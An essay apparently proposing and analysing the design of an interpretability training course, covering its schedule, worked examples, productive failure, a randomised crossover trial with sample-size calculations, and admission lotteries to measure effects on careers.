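| Monday | Worked solution: one attention head | Attention heads with steps missing | Build a small transformer, with only tests to check it |
| Tuesday | Worked solution and exercise: hooks and attention weights | Attempt (1:00), then lesson (2:00): why induction needs two layers | Find the induction heads in a new model |
| Wednesday | Linear probe: full solution, then one step missing | Linear probe, with only tests to check it | Attempt (4:00), then lesson (5:00): does the model use this direction? |
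| Thursday | Test, then choice of open problem | Open problem, or more practice and a second test | Open problem; ten minutes with a mentor |
| Friday | Open problem | Open problem; ten minutes with a mentor | Five-minute reports, including failures |

Each of the first three days starts with a ten-minute test in which trainees write the first step of that day's procedure. On Tuesday morning, anyone who can already write the first line of a hook goes straight to the exercise, while the others study the solution. They can ask an AI assistant for hints and explanations, but not for code.

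In Tuesday's attempt, each pair gets a small one-layer model and a small two-layer model, and sees that only the two-layer model can continue a repeated sequence. They have an hour to invent a rule that would let one layer do it, and can try each rule by hand on a sequence such as A B C A. Many will probably suggest that the last A should look for the token after the first A. The teacher then asks how the attention head would recognise that token, since nothing at B's position records that A came before it.

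Wednesday's attempt is about a common mistake with probes. Three researchers have each found a direction that predicts whether a statement is true. Each adds the direction to the model's internal activity and counts how many of 100 answers change:

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Answers changed | Answers changed by a random direction of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4 | 3 |
| B | 90% | 40 | 4 |
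| C | 90% | 40 | 38 |

Trainees first see only the accuracy and the number of answers changed, and rank the directions by how much the model seems to use them. They will probably rank B and C equally. They can then ask for one more experiment, and the pairs who ask for a random direction are shown the last column. The researcher who tested C added a vector so large that almost any direction would have disrupted the model. In the lesson, the teacher compares the experiments people asked for and explains why the result for B is better evidence than the other two.

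### The rule for moving on

On Thursday morning, trainees write the first step in solving each of five short problems. They then have 30 minutes to fit a probe to new data and compare it with a control, without hints or an AI assistant. They move on to an open problem if they get at least four first steps right and their code passes its tests. Yes-or-no questions would be quicker to mark, but someone who guessed on all five would get at least four right 19% of the time.

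A five-question test is crude. A trainee who can do 90% of such first steps will get at least four of the five right 92% of the time, but one who can do only 70% will do so 53% of the time. A wrong result does little harm, though. Trainees who fail practise the steps they missed and take another version at 3:00. Those who fail again still start on Friday, on a problem whose first experiment a mentor has already chosen.

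The others choose from about ten narrow questions, such as whether a probe fitted to statements about cities also works on statements about arithmetic. They can let AI agents write code if they can explain every result. Before meeting a mentor, each pair writes down its next experiment, the result it expects and the result that would make it drop the idea. With 15 pairs, three mentors need about 50 minutes for a round of meetings.

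The evidence for these choices varies a lot:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Faded worked solutions for procedures | Supported by experiments, mostly in mathematics |
| A similar exercise straight after each solution | Supported by an experiment with programmers |
| Using first-step tests to decide how much help to give | Extrapolated from algebra tutors |
| An attempt before the lesson for concepts | Extrapolated, mainly from school pupils |
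| A lesson built on trainees' own attempts | Extrapolated from classroom studies, mostly without random assignment |
| Hints but no code from an AI assistant | Extrapolated from pupils and programmers |
| A short list of open problems | Extrapolated from law students |
| Mentor feedback on written predictions | Guess |
| The pass mark, and starting open problems on Thursday | Guess |
| The division of the five weeks | Guess |

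### Objections from the three sides

Supporters of open problems could object that the course still trains people for the wrong job. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that researchers must design experiments and make decisions under uncertainty, while ARENA's exercises are small and come with tests and a correct answer. Its author, a research manager at MATS, would make ARENA's material an entry requirement and spend four weeks on one-week research projects. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replies that this would probably be more effective for people who already know the material, but that most people struggle to get through it alone. Another commenter thinks trainees would be out of practice and organisers would end up supplying projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals.

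John Wentworth could object to both plans. If a pair can answer a question in two days, the method for answering it is probably fairly clear, so they get little practice at finding one. This is a gap in the course. A month on an unsolved problem might fill it, but nobody has tested that either.

Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller would probably object most to Tuesday's hour of struggle, because trainees have to keep track of two layers, several token positions and what each head can read. The student teachers who had to invent a solution also learned less than those who studied one. Practising with attention weights in the morning should make the problem easier, but no one knows whether it would help enough.

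Kapur might object that an hour is too short, since his pupils had almost two hours for an easier problem. The teaching assistants would also have only a few minutes to read everyone's attempts and plan a lesson around them. If trainees learned little, the reason might be that the course did productive failure badly. The organisers should therefore try the problems on at least one cohort before testing the method.

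### A trial of the two orders

A course could test its most doubtful choice, putting the attempt before the lesson, without giving anyone less teaching. The organisers would randomly split each cohort in half. For two of the four concepts, chosen by lot, the first half would attempt the problem for an hour and then have the lesson, while the second half would have the lesson first and then work on the same problem. The halves would swap for the other two concepts, so everyone would experience both orders, as the Harvard physics students experienced both lectures and active classes.

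Both halves should get the same lesson, in which the teacher goes through five wrong answers from an earlier cohort. Otherwise the halves would differ in what they were taught as well as in the order. But the teacher then can't respond to each person's own attempt, and Kapur considers such responses important.

Four weeks after the course, everyone takes a test on a supervised video call without an AI assistant. For each concept, the test has several questions about the idea and one unfamiliar task. For the concept about directions, trainees could read an invented paper in which researchers switched off a group of neurons, saw a model's arithmetic get worse, and concluded that the neurons store arithmetic. They would then say which comparison is missing and what they would do next. Two people who didn't teach on the course mark the answers without knowing who wrote them or which order the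 writer had.

Trainees also rate their understanding from 1 to 10 after each concept and again just before the test. If the order that trainees rate higher leads to lower test scores, the organisers will know that they would have chosen the wrong method by relying on their usual survey.

The organisers should publish their choice of main outcome and their analysis plan in advance, so they can't pick whichever result looks best. A reasonable main outcome is the average score on the concept questions and unfamiliar tasks.

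### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the true difference is *g* = 0.36, the average advantage that Sinha and Kapur found for attempting a problem first. If each person experienced only one order, the number needed in each group would be

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.842)^2}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is its *power*. The trial needs 122 people per group, or 244 in total. Enrolling them would take nine cohorts of 29, the size of ARENA's seventh course, or about three years at three courses a year.

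The trial can be much smaller if everyone experiences both orders, because each person's scores are compared with their own. If *r* is the correlation between a person's scores under the two orders, the total becomes

$$n = \frac{2(1-r)(1.96+0.842)^2}{g^2}$$

With *r* = 0.5, about 61 people are enough. Two cohorts of 29 would fall just short, and three would leave room for dropouts. The correlation is an assumption, so the organisers should estimate it from the pilot:

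| True difference | One order each: total people | Both orders, *r* = 0.3 | Both orders, *r* = 0.5 | Both orders, *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 786 | 275 | 197 | 118 |
| 0.36 | 244 | 85 | 61 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 126 | 44 | 32 | 19 |

A trial with 61 people would have a margin of error of about 0.25. If the measured difference were 0.1, the true advantage of attempting first could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.35, so the result would be weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

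Dropouts also distort the comparison less when everyone experiences both orders. When someone skips the test, both orders lose that person's scores, whereas in a trial with separate groups, one group might lose more of its weaker members than the other.

### Partners, earlier topics and teachers

During these sessions, the organisers should pair people from the same half of the cohort and put the halves in separate rooms. Otherwise, people who have had the lesson could give it away to those who haven't. After two hours everyone has had both the lesson and the problem, so talking at lunch would give away little.

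Partners' results will still be somewhat alike, so 61 people in pairs provide less information than 61 people working alone. If the advantage each person gets from a particular order has a correlation of 0.2 between partners, the trial needs 1.2 times as many people, or 73, and three full cohorts would still be enough.

A person's experience with one concept may also affect the next. Someone who has struggled usefully with induction heads might start looking for their own answer during later lessons, which would shrink the measured difference between the two orders. Inventing may also take practice, as the experiment with two problems on ratios suggested, so the first attempt might show less benefit than later ones. Drawing lots for the order in each cohort stops one method from always coming first. The organisers can also compare the results for the first and last concepts, though with 61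 people they could detect only a large change.

Teachers can't avoid knowing which order they are using, and one who favors productive failure might give a livelier lesson when it follows an attempt. Each teacher should therefore teach both orders equally often from the same slides, and someone should check recordings for differences in how much time or help students get. Asking teachers beforehand which order they expect to work better would show whether the results follow their expectations.

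This trial can't settle the argument between Hindmarch and *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Both say that the benefit of spending those weeks on research projects is hard to measure. To settle it, the organisers would have to give half of each cohort exercises and the other half projects, then have outsiders mark a final project without knowing which group each person was in. Nobody can take the whole course both ways, so detecting a difference of 0.36 would again take 244 people.

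### A lottery near the admission line

Organisers could test whether a course changes careers by admitting their strongest applicants as usual, then filling the remaining places by lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes near misses as people who would have been a good fit if the program had more places.

Program staff can't reliably rank such people anyway. MATS is confident that its overall application score can identify weak applicants, especially the bottom 30%. But in its analysis of mentor ratings, MATS calls fine-grained ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork", because so much depends on things an application doesn't show.

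Suppose ARENA drew lots for ten places among 20 applicants in each course. If 60% of those who got a place worked in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 40% of those who didn't, the trial would need about 97 people in each group, or ten courses, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were 10 points instead of 20, it would need 39 courses, so several programs would have to combine their results.

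MATS could do this faster, but Ryan Kidd's objection that mentors want the strongest candidates would apply. As a compromise, willing mentors could choose their first fellow themselves and name two acceptable candidates for their last place. If 50 mentors did this, two cohorts would be enough to detect the 20-point difference.

Selective programs in other fields have already used lotteries. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) studied three summer programs for high-achieving American high-school students. The sample was 2,084 students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. The organisers wanted all their best applicants to get a place, so they drew lots to decide which of the three programs those students would attend. Applicants just below them got either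 a place in the online program or nothing.

Within six years, 52% of students without a place had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The researchers estimate that an offer from either residential program raised this to 64%. This comparison is indirect because all the highest-ranked applicants got an offer of some kind. Its result agreed with those from the purely random comparisons.

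Career data should come from public records because applicants without places may be less likely to answer surveys. In the trial's first long survey, 85–90% of the students with places replied, but only 65% of those without did. The trial used college records for its main results, which avoided this problem. AI safety programs could similarly use public profiles and publications.

Rejected applicants may also get in later. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a two-day workshop that admitted applicants by lottery within each research area. Of the 163 women in the comparison group, 42 reapplied and 28 eventually attended. The researchers analyzed every woman in her original group, then adjusted for the difference in attendance. If the same share of ARENA's comparison group got in later, a true difference of 20 points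 would look like about 17, and the trial would need about 140 people per group instead of 97.

The economics workshop increased the share of women in tenured or tenure-track jobs by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 22. Political scientists later ran a similar program with 191 women and found almost no lasting effect on their careers, although participants rated it highly. A positive result from one lottery is therefore weak evidence about other programs, even those that use the same format in another field.

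The precedent closest to AI safety comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and has long had ties to the AI safety community. It randomly admitted 15 people to a workshop and compared them with 17 others. A year later there was no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise, but groups that small could detect only very large effects. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* had no comparison group, which it acknowledges as a weakness.

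ARENA has looked at applicants near its admission line, and Hindmarch says in his reply to the proposal for research projects that attending seemed to make a difference. But ARENA hasn't published the analysis, and the course's reputation might explain the result. A lottery couldn't rule out the effect of reputation either. Cohodes and colleagues found that the summer programs probably worked mainly by helping students apply to better colleges, with only small gains in study skills. To separate skills from reputation and contacts, ARENA could give everyone in its lottery the same supervised test a few months after the course.
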